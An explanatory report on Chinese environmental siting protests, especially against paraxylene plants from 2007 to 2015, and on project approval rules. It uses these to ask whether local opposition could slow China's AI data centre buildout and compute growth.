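# Environmental protest in China and forecasts of its AI buildout

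## The claim that residents cannot slow China's AI buildout

Since the 2000s, residents in many parts of China have protested against chemical plants, waste incinerators, nuclear fuel facilities and dams near their homes. This kind of collective opposition to a planned or running facility is called siting protest. In some cases officials responded with a reversal, meaning they dropped, moved or paused the project.

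China is building AI data centres on a very large scale, and forecasts of how much AI it will be able to develop and run depend partly on how many it builds and how soon. Local opposition has become a serious obstacle to data centres in the United States, but many accounts of the competition between the two countries assume it will play no part in China. Protests in China against other kinds of facility are a reason to examine that assumption.

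### Why an AI data centre can be a bad neighbour

An AI data centre is a building, or more often a campus of buildings, that holds thousands of specialised chips and the equipment that powers and cools them. Companies use the chips to train AI models and answer users' requests. The chips' processing capacity is called compute. A country's compute depends on how many chips it has and how many powered buildings it has to put them in.

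One large Chinese data center campus is in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, in northern China. *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026), a profile by the research group Epoch AI that relies partly on satellite images, puts the campus's IT power (the electricity that the computing equipment alone can draw) at 221 megawatts and its capital cost at $8.4 billion. Epoch AI expects the campus to reach 700 megawatts in the third quarter of 2027.

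Complaints about data centres are fairly consistent. In *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows*, Smolaks (2026), an analyst at the Uptime Institute, which sets standards for data centres, lists noise and air pollution, heavy use of power, land and water, reliance on tax breaks, and few local jobs. Smolaks adds that people have recently begun to complain about higher electricity bills too. In a Politico poll of US voters, support for a new local data centre would halve if it added $10 to monthly energy bills.

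Some of these grounds exist in China too. AFP's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI* (2026) describes a constant hum from Huawei's largest data centre, in the southwestern province of Guizhou. CNA's *China's 'potato capital' cultivates new crop of data centres* (2026) reports that data centres are replacing potato farms in Ulanqab, a region prone to drought, and that the boom has raised questions about water.

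### How people state the claim

Shao (2024) made an early version of this claim in an October commentary for Fortune, *The U.S. leads on chips, but China has an underrated advantage*. Shao argued that American democracy has "several bottlenecks and veto points", such as local legislation and community hearings, that would delay or even halt new data centres. Shao expected Chinese local governments to welcome such projects because they bring jobs and tax revenue and use land with little value for farming.

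Two years later the contrast had become a regular part of news coverage. In November 2026 CBS News' *While many Americans resist, China embraces AI data center boom* described "smooth sailing for the Chinese AI firms" and contrasted it with the opposition that American companies face. CNN reported in October from Ulanqab, where companies plan nearly 90 data centres. A summary of that report by China Money Network (2026), an outlet that covers Chinese investment, says public opposition is "notably absent in China", which helps the country build quickly. Another summary, KABC's *China Expands AI Data Centers as Technology Race With US Intensifies* (2026), says only that Chinese projects face fewer local obstacles than some American ones, a claim that is much easier to defend.

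In the South China Morning Post article *Backlash vs boom*, Chen (2026) wrote that while US residents and localities fight data centres, "regional officials in China are embracing them". An editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, *'US data, computing in China' is more than just a tongue-in-cheek phrase* (2026), discussed an online joke that American companies should build their data centres in China. It credited China with the ability to coordinate industry and infrastructure, and cited estimates that a 100-megawatt project takes about 12 months there, against more than three years for data centre projects in the United States. The estimated cost per megawatt was $5.5 million to $6.5 million in China and $8 million to $12 million in the US.

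This gap in building times is poor evidence that China's advantage lies in the silence of its residents. Global Times itself blames much of the American delay on the wait for grid connections. Shao reported that transformers and generators could take up to four years to arrive, and that the largest data centres in Northern Virginia faced a wait of up to three years for power on top of an existing wait of three to four years. Such delays could slow construction even in a country with no protests.

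### The reasons behind it

One good reason for the claim is the priority that the central government gives to data centres. Its East Data, West Computing policy, named in 2021, places them in designated hubs, many of them inland, to serve the richer coast. KABC reports a five-year, $560 billion plan for computing and information systems. *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026), by the consultancy Trivium China, reports that the vice premier toured data centres in Beijing, Hebei and Inner Mongolia in mid-May 2026 to inspect progress on a national computing network. A local official who gave way to protesters over a data centre would be doing so on an issue that Beijing is watching closely.

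AFP notes that dissent in China is "tightly controlled", especially around central policy, and data centres fall under central policy. This is probably the strongest reason to expect few visible protests. It also makes their absence harder to interpret, since the same controls discourage people from telling a reporter that they would like to protest.

Local officials compete to host data centres. Chen describes towns and counties across the country winning investment away from major cities. The coastal town of Shatian, in Guangdong, is to have a 100 billion yuan ($14.7 billion) computing park on a barren island by 2030, and Jiashan county, next to Shanghai, has opened the first phase of a 5 billion yuan data centre. Inner Mongolia signed 12 computing projects worth 186 billion yuan in a single day, according to The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects* (2026). Officials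 who have competed for a project have little wish to lose it. It is less clear that residents gain as much. Researchers at DSET, a Taiwanese institute, told AFP that Guizhou's economy grew by an average of 7.4% a year over the past decade, while its wage growth was second to last in the country.

Many of the new sites have few neighbours, which also supports the claim, though its proponents mention this less often. Companies go to Ulanqab mainly because electricity there costs only 0.3 to 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour, according to Caixin Global (2026), and the cold, dry climate makes cooling easier. Such choices also keep data centres away from dense cities, but not all are built in remote places. The Yangtze River Delta, the crowded region around Shanghai, still ranks first for data centre competitiveness in an analysis by the energy research firm BNEF, reported in The Star's *China is building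 an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026), although BNEF expects high power prices and energy quotas to limit growth there.

### The American contrast

Opposition in the United States is much easier to document. In a Gallup poll conducted in March (Gallup, 2026), seven in ten US adults opposed an AI data centre near them. Some 48% of all respondents were strongly opposed and 27% were in favour (The Washington Times, 2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that opposition to new data centres in respondents' areas rose from 49% in a survey that ended in March to 61% in June and July. The two pollsters' March results differ by about twenty points, so the exact level of opposition depends on who asks and how.

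The figures for the money at stake come from Data Center Watch, a tracker run by an analyst at the firm 10a Labs. According to its *Q1 2026* (2026), local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion between January and March 2026. For all of 2025, the tracker counted 48 projects worth $156 billion, Fortune (2026) reported.

These totals combine cancelled projects with delayed ones. Fortune puts cancellations at 25 in 2025 and a little over 20 in the first quarter of 2026, so most of the 75 were probably delays, if the two counts cover similar projects. Smolaks adds that cancellations typically come very early, during land purchase, zoning or planning. In the cases Smolaks describes from early 2026, developers had not yet spent any money on physical infrastructure. The $130 billion mostly measures planned projects, which developers can move elsewhere.

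Residents' objections do not always stop projects in the United States either. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, and Fortune reports that construction began weeks later.

On July 14, 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed an order that halts new data centres needing more than 50 megawatts while officials study their effects on the grid, water, air and climate goals. The pause can last up to a year, according to the Associated Press's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026). Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) calls it the first statewide moratorium and notes that large power users in the state, including data centres, were seeking connections for more than 12 gigawatts. Maine's legislature had passed an 18-month pause earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it.

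### Three claims that need different evidence

The claim that residents cannot slow China's AI buildout can mean three things. The first is that residents do not object. The second, the site claim, is that their objections do not stop individual data centres. The third, the national claim, is that their objections do not reduce China's total compute, even if they block some sites. CNN's report makes the first claim, at least as China Money Network summarises it. Shao's point about veto points is closest to the site claim, and Global Times's point about national coordination is closest to the national claim.

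Showing that residents do not object would require knowing what people near data centres think and do when it is safe to complain. Private surveys, petitions and records of complaints to local governments would help. A lack of reported protests is weak evidence, because people may keep quiet out of fear as well as contentment. The same doubt applies to AFP's interviews in Guizhou, where residents spoke well of the local data centres. One well-documented protest would show that "absent" is wrong, but not that protest makes any difference.

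The claim that residents cannot stop a data centre at a particular site can be tested only where residents objected, by looking at what officials did next. Sites without protest, however many there are, do not show how officials respond to it. Reports of protest against Chinese data centres are scarce, so most of the relevant evidence has to come from other facilities, such as chemical plants. The comparison is imperfect, because a data centre does not threaten its neighbours with a toxic leak and will probably provoke less fear. But chemical plants also brought investment that local officials wanted, and their opponents faced the same controls on dissent. If officials gave way over those plants, then local officials' support and control of dissent cannot by themselves guarantee that a data centre will go ahead.

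The claim that residents cannot slow China's AI buildout depends much less on the fate of any one site than on whether developers build the blocked project or an equivalent elsewhere, how long relocation takes, and whether China is short of sites. Even a hundred successful protests might not disprove the claim if developers built all hundred projects in another province.

If residents never object, then objections stop no sites, and if objections stop no sites, they can do little to the national total. The reverse does not follow, so evidence that residents do object does not automatically count against the claim about the national total. However, officials who expect trouble may avoid a place before anyone there has objected, in which case residents would have affected where data centres go without leaving a protest on record.

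American writers sometimes make the same inference from individual sites to the whole country. The University of Virginia National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) treats public opinion as a "critical resource" for AI, alongside land and electricity. It warns that the US effort to dominate AI will suffer without public support, and cites more than $100 billion in projects that opposition has stalled or blocked. That figure is evidence that objections stop or delay sites in the United States, but it doesn't measure how much compute the country will lack as a result, because it leaves out whatever the developers built instead.

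### From objection to national loss

For residents' resistance to matter in a forecast of China's compute, four things have to happen in order:

1. Residents object, and officials notice.
2. Officials give way, by dropping, moving or pausing the project.
3. The project does not reappear elsewhere.
4. The losses add up to less national capacity.

The American cases show how easily the chain can break. In Saline it broke at the second step. In Wisconsin, Smolaks reports, the developer Cloverleaf abandoned its plans in the village of Greenleaf after residents and local officials opposed them. That completes the first two steps but does not establish the third, since the company can still build in another town. Even with New York's moratorium, developers can still build in other states.

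Each step can happen only after the one before it, so the shares multiply, and the result can be small even when no single step is unlikely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one planned data centre in ten meets serious protest, that officials give way in three of every ten such cases, and that half of the projects they drop, move or pause are never built anywhere. China would then lose 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 1.5%, of its planned sites. The real shares could be far higher or lower, and the steps are not independent. For example, officials may give way more readily when they know the developer has another site in mind.

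Moving a project delays it, even if no capacity is lost in the end, and a forecast for a particular year would have to count that delay. China's fast construction shortens the delay, which supports the national claim. If the estimates in Global Times are right, restarting a 100-megawatt project takes about a year of construction, plus the time needed for new approvals.

The fourth step depends on scale and on what else is in short supply. At full load, the Ulanqab campus that Epoch AI describes would use about 1.9 terawatt-hours of electricity a year before cooling. BNEF expects Chinese data centres to use 329 terawatt-hours in 2030. Permanently losing a campus of that size would therefore remove roughly 0.6% of that total, or just under 2% at the campus's planned 700 megawatts. Protest would have to eliminate many such campuses to reduce the national total much.

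Chips may matter more than any of this. US export restrictions limit Chinese companies' access to advanced processors, and KABC notes that more buildings do not automatically mean more computing. Chen reports that some experts already worry about overbuilding. As long as China has more data center space than chips to fill it, losing a site reduces its computing power very little, because the chips can go into another building. If Chinese chipmakers make enough chips to fill that space, buildings and power will become the limit, and losing a site will reduce computing power more.

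## How projects are approved and why local officials fear protest

In China, the local government that tries to attract a factory often approves it too, and then has to deal with the neighbours if they object. Its officials have strong reasons both to want the investment and to avoid a protest. Whether they give way depends on which reasons are stronger and how far along the project is when residents object.

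### From the first negotiation to construction

A large industrial project usually begins with a private negotiation. City or county leaders offer a company land, tax breaks or cheap power, and residents may hear nothing until the two sides have agreed on the main terms. The company then needs permission to invest. Local agencies grant it for most projects, while some of the largest go to the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning agency, or to the State Council, China's cabinet. Residents have no formal role at this stage, but they can petition, which means asking a government office, often a higher one, to act on a complaint.

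Projects also have to fit local plans. Under the National People's Congress' *Ecological and Environmental Code* (2026), which took effect on 15 August 2026, developers need planning permits, and city governments set conditions that projects must meet to enter each environmental zone. Officials who draw up a plan for an industrial park that could harm the environment and directly affect the public must collect opinions at a meeting or hearing, or in some other way. They must then explain whether they accepted those opinions, but they don't have to accept any.

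An environmental review of a city's plans may constrain the city only weakly. In 2007 the coastal city of Xiamen had zoned one district for both petrochemicals and housing, according to Dialogue Earth's *Planning failure in Xiamen* (2007). The national environmental regulator called for a review of the area's plans, but no law obliged the city to follow the result, and an unnamed insider claimed that city officials had pressed the reviewers for a favourable report. Under the new Code, officials who approve a plan for a particular sector must treat its environmental review as an important basis for the decision, but they can reject its conclusions if they put an explanation on file.

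The next step is to acquire land. Village collectives own most rural land, so the local government has to expropriate it, with approval from the province or the State Council, before a company can build there. Since 2020 the Land Administration Law has required local officials to first assess the risk of unrest and post the terms in the affected villages for at least 30 days. They must hold a hearing if most affected members of the collective think the compensation plan breaks the law. These rules protect people who lose land but do little for those who keep their homes and will live beside the plant.

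The environmental impact assessment gives those neighbours their main formal chance to be heard. The developer writes it or pays a specialist firm to write it. A project that could do major damage needs a full report, one with minor effects needs a shorter statement, and one with minimal effects needs only a registration form. The Code requires developers to consult the affected public before seeking approval for projects that need a full report, so the class of a chemical plant or data centre largely determines how much say its neighbours get.

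The central environment ministry rules on nuclear facilities, projects that cross provincial borders and projects that need the State Council's approval. Provincial governments decide which offices handle the rest. Officials have 60 days to rule on a full report. They must refuse it if, for example, the site conflicts with environmental law or official plans, the pollution controls will not meet discharge standards, or the data are plainly wrong. If they find that a developer has not consulted the public adequately, they must order it to do so. Public opposition is not a listed ground for refusal, so a developer that consults properly can win approval for a plant that all its neighbours dislike. Residents can then ask for an administrative review or sue.

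Developers may start construction only after the approval, but some have started before it. According to the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, Zhou Shengxian, then the environment minister, named four causes of a significant rise in mass incidents, the official term for collective protests, petitions and disturbances. They included building before assessment, the weakness of the assessment system, and the gap between central policy and local practice.

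Once building starts, residents can report violations to regulators or to the officials above them. Environmental groups can sue polluters in the public interest if they have registered with the authorities at city level or above and have worked in the field for five years without breaking the law. Demonstrations need police permission, which police rarely give to people who oppose a local government project, so most protests over where a project is built are illegal from the start.

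The Code also requires a developer to submit the assessment again after a major change to an approved project's location, and to get a new review if construction starts more than five years after approval. Moving a plant therefore requires at least another round of paperwork and public notice, though officials at the new site may be eager to speed up the process.

### What the public may comment on

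The first detailed rules on public participation in environmental impact assessments took effect in March 2006. The US Congressional-Executive Commission on China republished them in Chinese as *Provisional Measures on Public Participation in Environmental Impact Assessments* (2006). A developer had to publish the main points of its assessment and offer a summary of the report, but it could do so through a single channel, such as a local newspaper or free leaflets. It had to accept comments for at least ten working days. It could consult the public through a questionnaire, a meeting or a hearing, and it chose whom to consult, though it had to include some people the project would affect.

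The replacement, the Ministry of Ecology and Environment's *环境影响评价公众参与办法* (2018) (Measures for Public Participation in Environmental Impact Assessment), took effect in January 2019 and is considerably stricter. The developer must publish the full draft report and announce it online, in a local newspaper and on posted notices, all within the same period of at least ten working days. If many people question the project's predicted effects or safety measures, the developer must hold a public meeting or hearing. It must also give reasons to anyone whose comment it rejects, if that person left contact details. The regulator then publishes the report for ten working days after accepting it, and an outline of it for five working days before deciding whether to approve the project.

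The 2018 measures also have limits that affect siting disputes. Complaints about land, compensation, property and jobs do not count as comments on the assessment, so residents have to take them to other offices. Regulators must not release information that endangers social stability. In an approved industrial park whose overall plan has already gone through public consultation, a developer whose project fits the plan can skip the first announcement and the posted notices, and the comment period falls to five working days. Residents there have their best chance to object when officials plan the park, years before residents know which factories will come.

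Ge's *China's New Environmental Governance Framework and the Future of Public Interest Litigation* explains that the new Code replaces the laws on which the 2018 participation measures rest. The ministry repealed 176 older documents on the day the Code took effect. Enviliance's *China Repeals 176 Regulatory Documents Ahead of Eco-Environmental Code Implementation* (2026) lists the main ones, and the participation measures are not among them, so they probably still apply wherever they do not conflict with the Code.

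Some local governments are shortening the process further. The Shanghai Municipal Bureau of Ecology and Environment's public participation rules, *上海市生态环境影响评价公众参与办法* (2026), require developers to collect comments on a full report for only five working days. Developers can skip posted notices in areas that officials have assessed in advance. The regulator approves some projects based on the developer's written promise to comply, and it publishes nothing about these projects until it has decided.

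Shanghai has also cut the number of projects that need any environmental assessment. Total filings fell by about 78.3% between 2020 and 2025, according to the Shanghai Municipal Bureau of Ecology and Environment's *《〈建设项目环境影响评价分类管理名录〉上海市实施细化规定（2026年版）》（征求意见稿）编制说明* (2026), a note on a draft list of which projects need which assessment. The bureau presents this as a gain for business and credits the reforms with speeding up projects by Tesla and other companies. Because of the reforms, many more projects now reach construction without anyone having to consult residents.

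### Why officials want projects and dread unrest

Local governments keep a share of the taxes that companies pay, and their leaders compete for promotion. Economic growth has long counted heavily in promotions, which is one reason towns and counties now seek data centres. *Local Governance in China* argues that relations between the central and local governments lead local officials to discount residents' interests, and that this partly explains why mass incidents have continued even as the government spends more on rural incomes and social services.

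The main counterweight is the "one-vote veto". Superiors score local leaders on many tasks but designate some failures as so serious that just one cancels all other achievements and can block or end a career. The central government has applied the veto to areas including family planning, schooling, pollution and poverty relief, according to *How Zero-Tolerance Accountability Rules Can Produce “Lying Flat” Officials*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre on China's economy.

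In a 2025 study described in the brief, Yi Chen, Qiang He, Jiaqi Liu and Li-An Zhou examined how the veto affects officials' behaviour. They compared local government activity in 276 cities in the 28 days before and after workplace accidents that killed at least three people. Before a 2018 reform, officials tried to make up for an accident, and in the following weeks new company registrations rose by about 9.7% and environmental penalties by about 2.8%. After the reform made such accidents a veto item, both increases disappeared, apparently because officials saw no point in trying. Major accidents fell from 223 in 2017 to 39 in 2022, though pandemic closures may explain part of the drop.

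The logic for accidents probably applies to protests too. Officials have the most to lose while a dispute is still growing and their superiors have not yet recorded a serious failure, which gives officials a strong reason to settle it early by whatever means is quickest.

Officials will also sacrifice some growth when they risk a veto on promotion. *The Role of Career Incentives in Environmental Regulation*, a study of 286 cities by Wu, Feng and Ma, found that linking promotion to pollution targets significantly cut industrial sulphur dioxide emissions but hurt the economy.

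Superiors have often set numerical targets for unrest. In 2013 the Party secretary of Hefei, the capital of Anhui province, proposed ranking counties and districts every month by their number of "abnormal" petitions and mass petitions, according to a Chinese newspaper commentary translated by the human rights group Dui Hua (2013). *Interest articulation, social stability and public governance* reports that some grassroots governments responded to targets of zero incidents, backed by the veto, by intercepting petitioners on their way to higher offices, striking cases from the record and detaining people.

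Officials face these penalties because of the disturbance, not the grievance behind it. They can avoid them by dropping the plant or by persuading, paying or silencing residents. Fear of protest therefore does not make officials sympathetic to protesters, and it can lead to a cancelled project in one city and a wave of arrests in another.

The scoring system has also changed. Wang (2018), in *Reassessing the Performance Evaluation System in the Xi Jinping Era*, argues that the older model of soft targets, hard targets and vetoes no longer explains how officials behave under Xi. Accountability for pollution has become more personal. Under revised rules that the Party and government issued in August 2026 (Xinhua, *中共中央办公厅 国务院办公厅印发《党政领导干部生态环境损害责任追究办法》*, 2026), local leaders answer for serious environmental damage for life, even after they move to another post. Approving a dirty plant can therefore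 put a mayor at risk long after any protest has ended.

### Rating the risk of unrest

In the early 2010s the central government tried to make officials estimate how likely a project was to cause unrest before they approved it, a practice called social stability risk assessment. Guangdong, a southern manufacturing province, introduced these assessments in 2011. Local governments there had to estimate how likely a mass disturbance was, how many people would join and how large it would become, according to *Public opposition defuses nuclear plans* (Qiu, 2013).

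National rules followed in 2012. Local governments that wanted the NDRC's or the State Council's approval for a project had until then submitted only environmental and land assessments, Qiu reports. Now they needed a stability assessment too. Under the NDRC's rules, the developer first studies the risks itself. A body that the local government chooses then writes the official assessment and gives the project one of three ratings:

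- **High:** most residents object strongly, and a large mass incident is possible.
- **Medium:** some residents object strongly, and conflict is possible.
- **Low:** most residents accept the project, and officials can deal with the few who object.

The NDRC refuses projects rated high or medium risk, and may approve a low-risk project if the measures for controlling the risk are reliable. On paper this is a much stricter test than the environmental assessment, where opposition alone is not a ground for refusal. It also gives local governments a motive to rate every project they want as low risk.

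The evidence on which tendency prevails is mixed. In Guangdong, officials suspended 54 major policies and 36 large projects in 2011 after rating them as high risks, according to Qiu's sources in the province's political and legal apparatus. That suggests the assessments can stop risky proposals, although the sources had an interest in showing that the new system worked, and suspended projects may resume later. The central government has also used stability assessments against local wishes. The NDRC ordered one for a planned steel mill in Anhui that had already completed its environmental assessment and was close to approval, according to China Daily (2013).

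*Handling social risks in government-driven mega project* is a case study of the Jixian Industrial Park in western China, where the local government dominated the process. It sets out measures to prevent, reduce and control trouble before and during the project. A social stability risk assessment of this kind helps officials manage opposition more than it helps them decide whether to build. *Social stability risk assessment and economic competitiveness in China* describes the assessment as the mainstream tool for large projects in every sector. Governments rarely publish the ratings, so outsiders cannot tell how many projects fail.

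### Tighter control of organising

Organising a protest has become much riskier since the mid-2010s. A 2013 legal interpretation lets courts treat a defamatory post as a crime once it has 500 shares or 5,000 views. In 2015 the legislature made it an offence to repeatedly organise or fund illegal gatherings that disturb public order. Since 2017 people who set up online chat groups have had to manage what members post, which discourages neighbours from using the groups to plan a march.

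People who might help residents have come under pressure too. In July 2015 police began to detain or question about 300 lawyers and activists. A law that took effect in January 2017 put foreign non-profit groups under police supervision and made it harder for Chinese organisations to accept their money. Environmental groups can still operate, but they can sue only if they have no record of legal violations, which gives them good reason to stay away from unauthorised protests.

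The authorities have also made protests harder to count. In 2016 police detained Lu Yuyu, a blogger who had spent years compiling reports of protests across China from social media, and a court later sentenced Lu to four years in prison. Any fall in known protests after Lu's detention is therefore partly due to fewer people recording them.

### How protests can become rarer while officials still fear them

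Fewer protests could mean that officials have become confident enough to ignore residents, or that they now drop or move the most provocative projects before anyone marches. As an invented example, suppose companies propose 100 plants, ten of which would set off large protests. Without early screening, officials face ten protests and perhaps give way in four. If screening leads them to move or cancel eight of the ten projects, only two protests remain. An observer would see protests fall by 80% and might see no reversals, yet public opposition, actual or expected, would have changed eight projects instead of four.

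Screening would also limit protests to plants whose risk officials misjudged and plants they wanted badly enough to accept the risk. Officials are less likely to give up plants they badly want, so protesters could succeed less often even if officials feared unrest as much as before.

Officials do screen some projects for the risk of unrest. Guangdong suspended projects in 2011 because of forecast unrest, so some of them may never have drawn protesters. Provinces now advise companies on sites very early. Haibao News' *Shandong Introduces 8 Measures to Deepen Environmental Impact Assessment Reforms* (2026) describes stronger preliminary guidance for companies that are unsure whether officials will approve a location. Shandong presents this as a service to investors, but it also lets officials easily steer a plant away from a crowded district before the company has spent much or announced anything.

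Repression and screening probably both contribute, and counting protests is not enough to tell how much each matters. But they should have different effects on where plants are built. If officials mostly screen, unpopular kinds of plant should move away from dense neighbourhoods over time, and projects should be dropped between the first negotiation and the public notice. If officials mostly repress, such plants should keep opening near homes, and complaints should accumulate in petition offices while few people protest in the streets.

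## Protests against paraxylene plants

Between 2007 and 2015, residents of six Chinese cities protested in large numbers against plants that make paraxylene (PX), a petrochemical. These protests are the best record of how officials respond when crowds they fear oppose an investment they want. Officials in all six cities announced some kind of concession, but they often did something different afterwards.

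### What PX is and how dangerous it is to make

Refineries separate paraxylene (PX) from petroleum. Chemical plants turn it into purified terephthalic acid (PTA), which manufacturers use to make polyester for clothes and plastic bottles. In 2005 China's demand for PX exceeded its own supply by 1.55 million tonnes, according to Liu, Li and colleagues' study of the Dalian protest, *A governance network perspective on environmental conflicts in China* (2016). Imports filled most of the gap, so planners in Beijing had a strong reason to want more plants.

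PX is toxic and flammable, but the magazine Chemistry World noted in 2011 that very few reports worldwide link it to environmental harm, because producers widely follow safety measures. Hong Dingyi, secretary general of a Chinese society of chemists and chemical engineers, told the magazine that whether a chemical pollutes depends on how companies run the plant. Liu and colleagues cite research that found no appreciable risk of health effects other than cancer, and other research that found chronic toxic effects in marine organisms. The World Health Organization's cancer agency considers the evidence too weak to say whether xylenes, the chemical family that includes PX, cause cancer.

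Much of the residents' case holds even if paraxylene (PX) itself is not very toxic. An environmental researcher in Xiamen told Chemistry World that the benzene and hydrogen sulfide involved in making PX are more toxic than PX. Other residents worried mainly about who would run the plant. An employee of the petrochemical company in Maoming accepted that products made with PX are harmless, but did not trust a discredited local government to prevent leaks.

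Residents also had little to gain. Maoming's petrochemical companies paid 24 billion yuan in tax in 2013, but only 1.5 billion of that stayed in the city, according to Dialogue Earth. In Dialogue Earth's *Local officials in China in muddle over protests*, the journalist Xia Youzhi argues that people may reasonably refuse even a safe plant, because the dispute is partly about their right to a say.

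Ma, in *Time to change the script on China´s PX protests*, wrote for Greenpeace that the public opposed paraxylene (PX) plants more strongly than any other kind of industrial project, and that equally risky projects did not have the same bad reputation. PX protests may therefore overstate what residents could achieve against projects they fear less.

### Xiamen, 2007

The Taiwanese group Xianglu planned a $1.48 billion plant in Xiamen, a port in the southeastern province of Fujian. The plant was to make 800,000 tonnes of PX a year, according to China Chemical Reporter's *PX and PTA Projects Kick off in Xiamen* (2007). The site was about 7 km from the city centre, in Haicang, which officials had zoned for both petrochemicals and housing.

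*Governing Environmental Conflicts in China* (Li, 2016), a doctoral thesis on ten disputes, describes what followed. In November 2006 Zhao Yufen, a scientist at Xiamen University, read in a local newspaper that construction of the paraxylene plant would begin soon. Zhao and five other academics wrote to the city government, arguing that such a plant should be at least 100 km from homes. City leaders met them in December but went ahead with the project.

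Zhao also belonged to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a national advisory body. At its session in March 2007, 105 members signed a proposal to move the plant. The NDRC sent a team to Xiamen. The team's leader concluded that the project met all the formal requirements and that it could not be stopped or moved. Construction started on 27 May.

By then the argument had spread far beyond the university. Residents were forwarding a text message that compared the plant to an atomic bomb and called for a march on 1 June. On 30 May the executive vice-mayor announced that construction had stopped, but between 8,000 and 10,000 people wearing yellow armbands still marched to the city government's headquarters. They called it a "walk", which avoided the word "demonstration".

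A week later the city accepted the national environmental regulator's advice to assess the whole of Haicang. The assessors reported in December that the district had room for a second city centre or a petrochemical zone, but not both. Dialogue Earth found that the report only hinted that the plans were unreasonable. The magazine Caijing took the report to mean that the risk was acceptable, because it quoted a passage that assessed the plant alone, without the combined effect of everything planned around it.

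The city then consulted the public. In an online vote, about 95% of people opposed the plant (55,376 to 3,078), but officials said a technical flaw had made the result inaccurate. They held two public discussions on 13 and 14 December, and on 19 December the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, endorsed moving the plant. At the end of the month the city and province decided to build it on the Gulei Peninsula in Zhangzhou, another city in Fujian.

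Moving the plant from Xiamen to Zhangzhou changed who had to live with the risk. Explosions there in 2013 and 2015 undermined the official campaign to convince people that PX was safe, according to Dialogue Earth's *Shanghai residents throng streets in ‘unprecedented’ anti-PX protest*. ChemNet, a chemical industry news service, linked the second explosion to firm prices across Asia for PTA, a chemical made from PX. The accidents suggest that people in Xiamen had good reason to worry about the plant, even if they exaggerated the dangers of PX itself.

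### Dalian, 2011

In Dalian, a northeastern port with nearly 6.7 million inhabitants, residents protested against a plant that was already running. The Fujia Dahua plant was 20 km from the city centre, and each year it made 700,000 tonnes of paraxylene and paid about 900 million yuan in tax. The National Development and Reform Commission had approved it in 2005, and Liu and colleagues found no report of a public hearing. Construction formally began in October 2007, five months before the national environmental regulator approved the environmental impact assessment.

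News of the Xiamen protest first alerted many Dalian residents, and a rumour spread that their city had accepted the plant that Xiamen had rejected. Explosions at a state oil company's site in July 2010 and July 2011 made people more nervous. On 8 August 2011 a typhoon breached a dyke that protected the PX plant. State television planned to report on the accident, but plant executives kept its crew out, and the programme's director withdrew the story on request.

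Six days later an anonymous message on social media drew about 12,000 people into the city centre. Police did not use violence to break up the protest. The city's top Party official, who had been in office for barely two months, talked with the protesters and promised to move the plant. The city government confirmed the promise two days later.

The plant soon restarted. In December a Beijing newspaper reported on an official letter implying that the city's Party committee had approved the restart. Officials still insisted that the plant would move, but they had begun to consider moving every petrochemical factory in the industrial park to an island, which would be far more expensive.

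Liu and colleagues interviewed 12 civil servants, protesters and experts to find out why the promise failed. Several interviewees doubted that the city could afford the move. The protest had no organisers, so nobody could keep up the pressure, and officials had removed the legal excuse for another protest by agreeing to the protesters' demand. Agencies in Beijing and Dalian still wanted the plant. Liu and colleagues think the Party official may have made the promise sincerely, since someone so new to the post had few ties to the project's backers.

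Officials had still made no final decision about moving the plant when the study appeared in 2016. Petrochemical investment in the city had continued, and in December 2015 the company Hengli began work on a large refining and petrochemical complex (Zhang 2015, *Construction of huge petrochemical plant begins in Dalian*).

The announcement misled people far from Dalian, since there was no lasting loss of capacity. Chemistry World called it the latest victory for environmental protest and counted the plant's whole output as lost. Partly for that reason, analysts forecast a shortage, and the price of paraxylene rose quickly.

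### Ningbo, 2012

Officials in Ningbo, an eastern port, used force against people protesting a planned PX plant and then dropped the project. Sinopec, a state oil company, had planned to add the plant at its refinery in Zhenhai district but had not started building it. Residents near Zhenhai's chemical zone had complained about pollution for years, and the district was preparing to resettle some villages with 9 billion yuan from the refinery. On 22 October 2012, more than 200 residents went to the district government, and some blocked a road junction.

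The protest spread to the city centre once people there learned about the PX plant. More than 1,000 people gathered on 26 October. Some threw bricks and bottles at police, who fired tear gas that night and detained 51 people. Li reports that 13 were later convicted. Another crowd of more than 1,000 gathered the next morning, and in the evening the city's Party secretary and mayor met residents' representatives. On 28 October the district government announced that the PX plant would not go ahead.

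Sinopec's project never returned, but Ningbo already produced PX. The same refinery had started up a 450,000-tonne PX plant years before the protest, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *HP Construction*. In 2016 another company, Zhongjin, opened a petrochemical complex in the city, according to Offshore Technology. Argus Media reports that the complex can produce up to 2 million tonnes of PX a year. There is no evidence that Zhongjin's plant replaced the one Sinopec dropped, so it does not count as a relocation. Still, Ningbo ended up making much more PX than it did before the protest.

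### Kunming, 2013

The NDRC approved a large refinery near Kunming, the capital of the southwestern province of Yunnan, in January 2013. The refinery was to process oil from a new pipeline through Myanmar, and the wider project included a paraxylene (PX) unit. On 4 May about 2,000 people gathered in a city-centre square, which police surrounded and closed to newcomers. Six days later the mayor promised not to build the PX project if most residents opposed it. More than 2,000 people protested again on 16 May, outside the provincial government. Dialogue Earth's *Will the Chinese public be persuaded that PX factories are safe?* puts the turnout at almost 3,000. The protest was largely peaceful, with one arrest at the start, and ended after the mayor promised to supervise the environmental assessment personally.

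Officials also made it harder to organise another protest. Late in May they required people to register their names to buy masks or have documents printed, and banned the sale of white T-shirts, which protesters might have used as a uniform. National newspapers criticised the rules, and officials withdrew the registration requirements within days. *Strangers assaulting the gate*, a thesis that compares three protests, credits environmental groups with steering Kunming's residents towards official channels.

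On 25 June the city published an assessment that found the refinery's risks acceptable. When an environmental group asked for the assessment of the PX unit, the environmental bureau replied that there was none. Residents had a month to comment on the refinery report, but construction began before the month was over. When Li's thesis appeared in 2016, officials were still planning the PX unit. The refinery opened in 2017.

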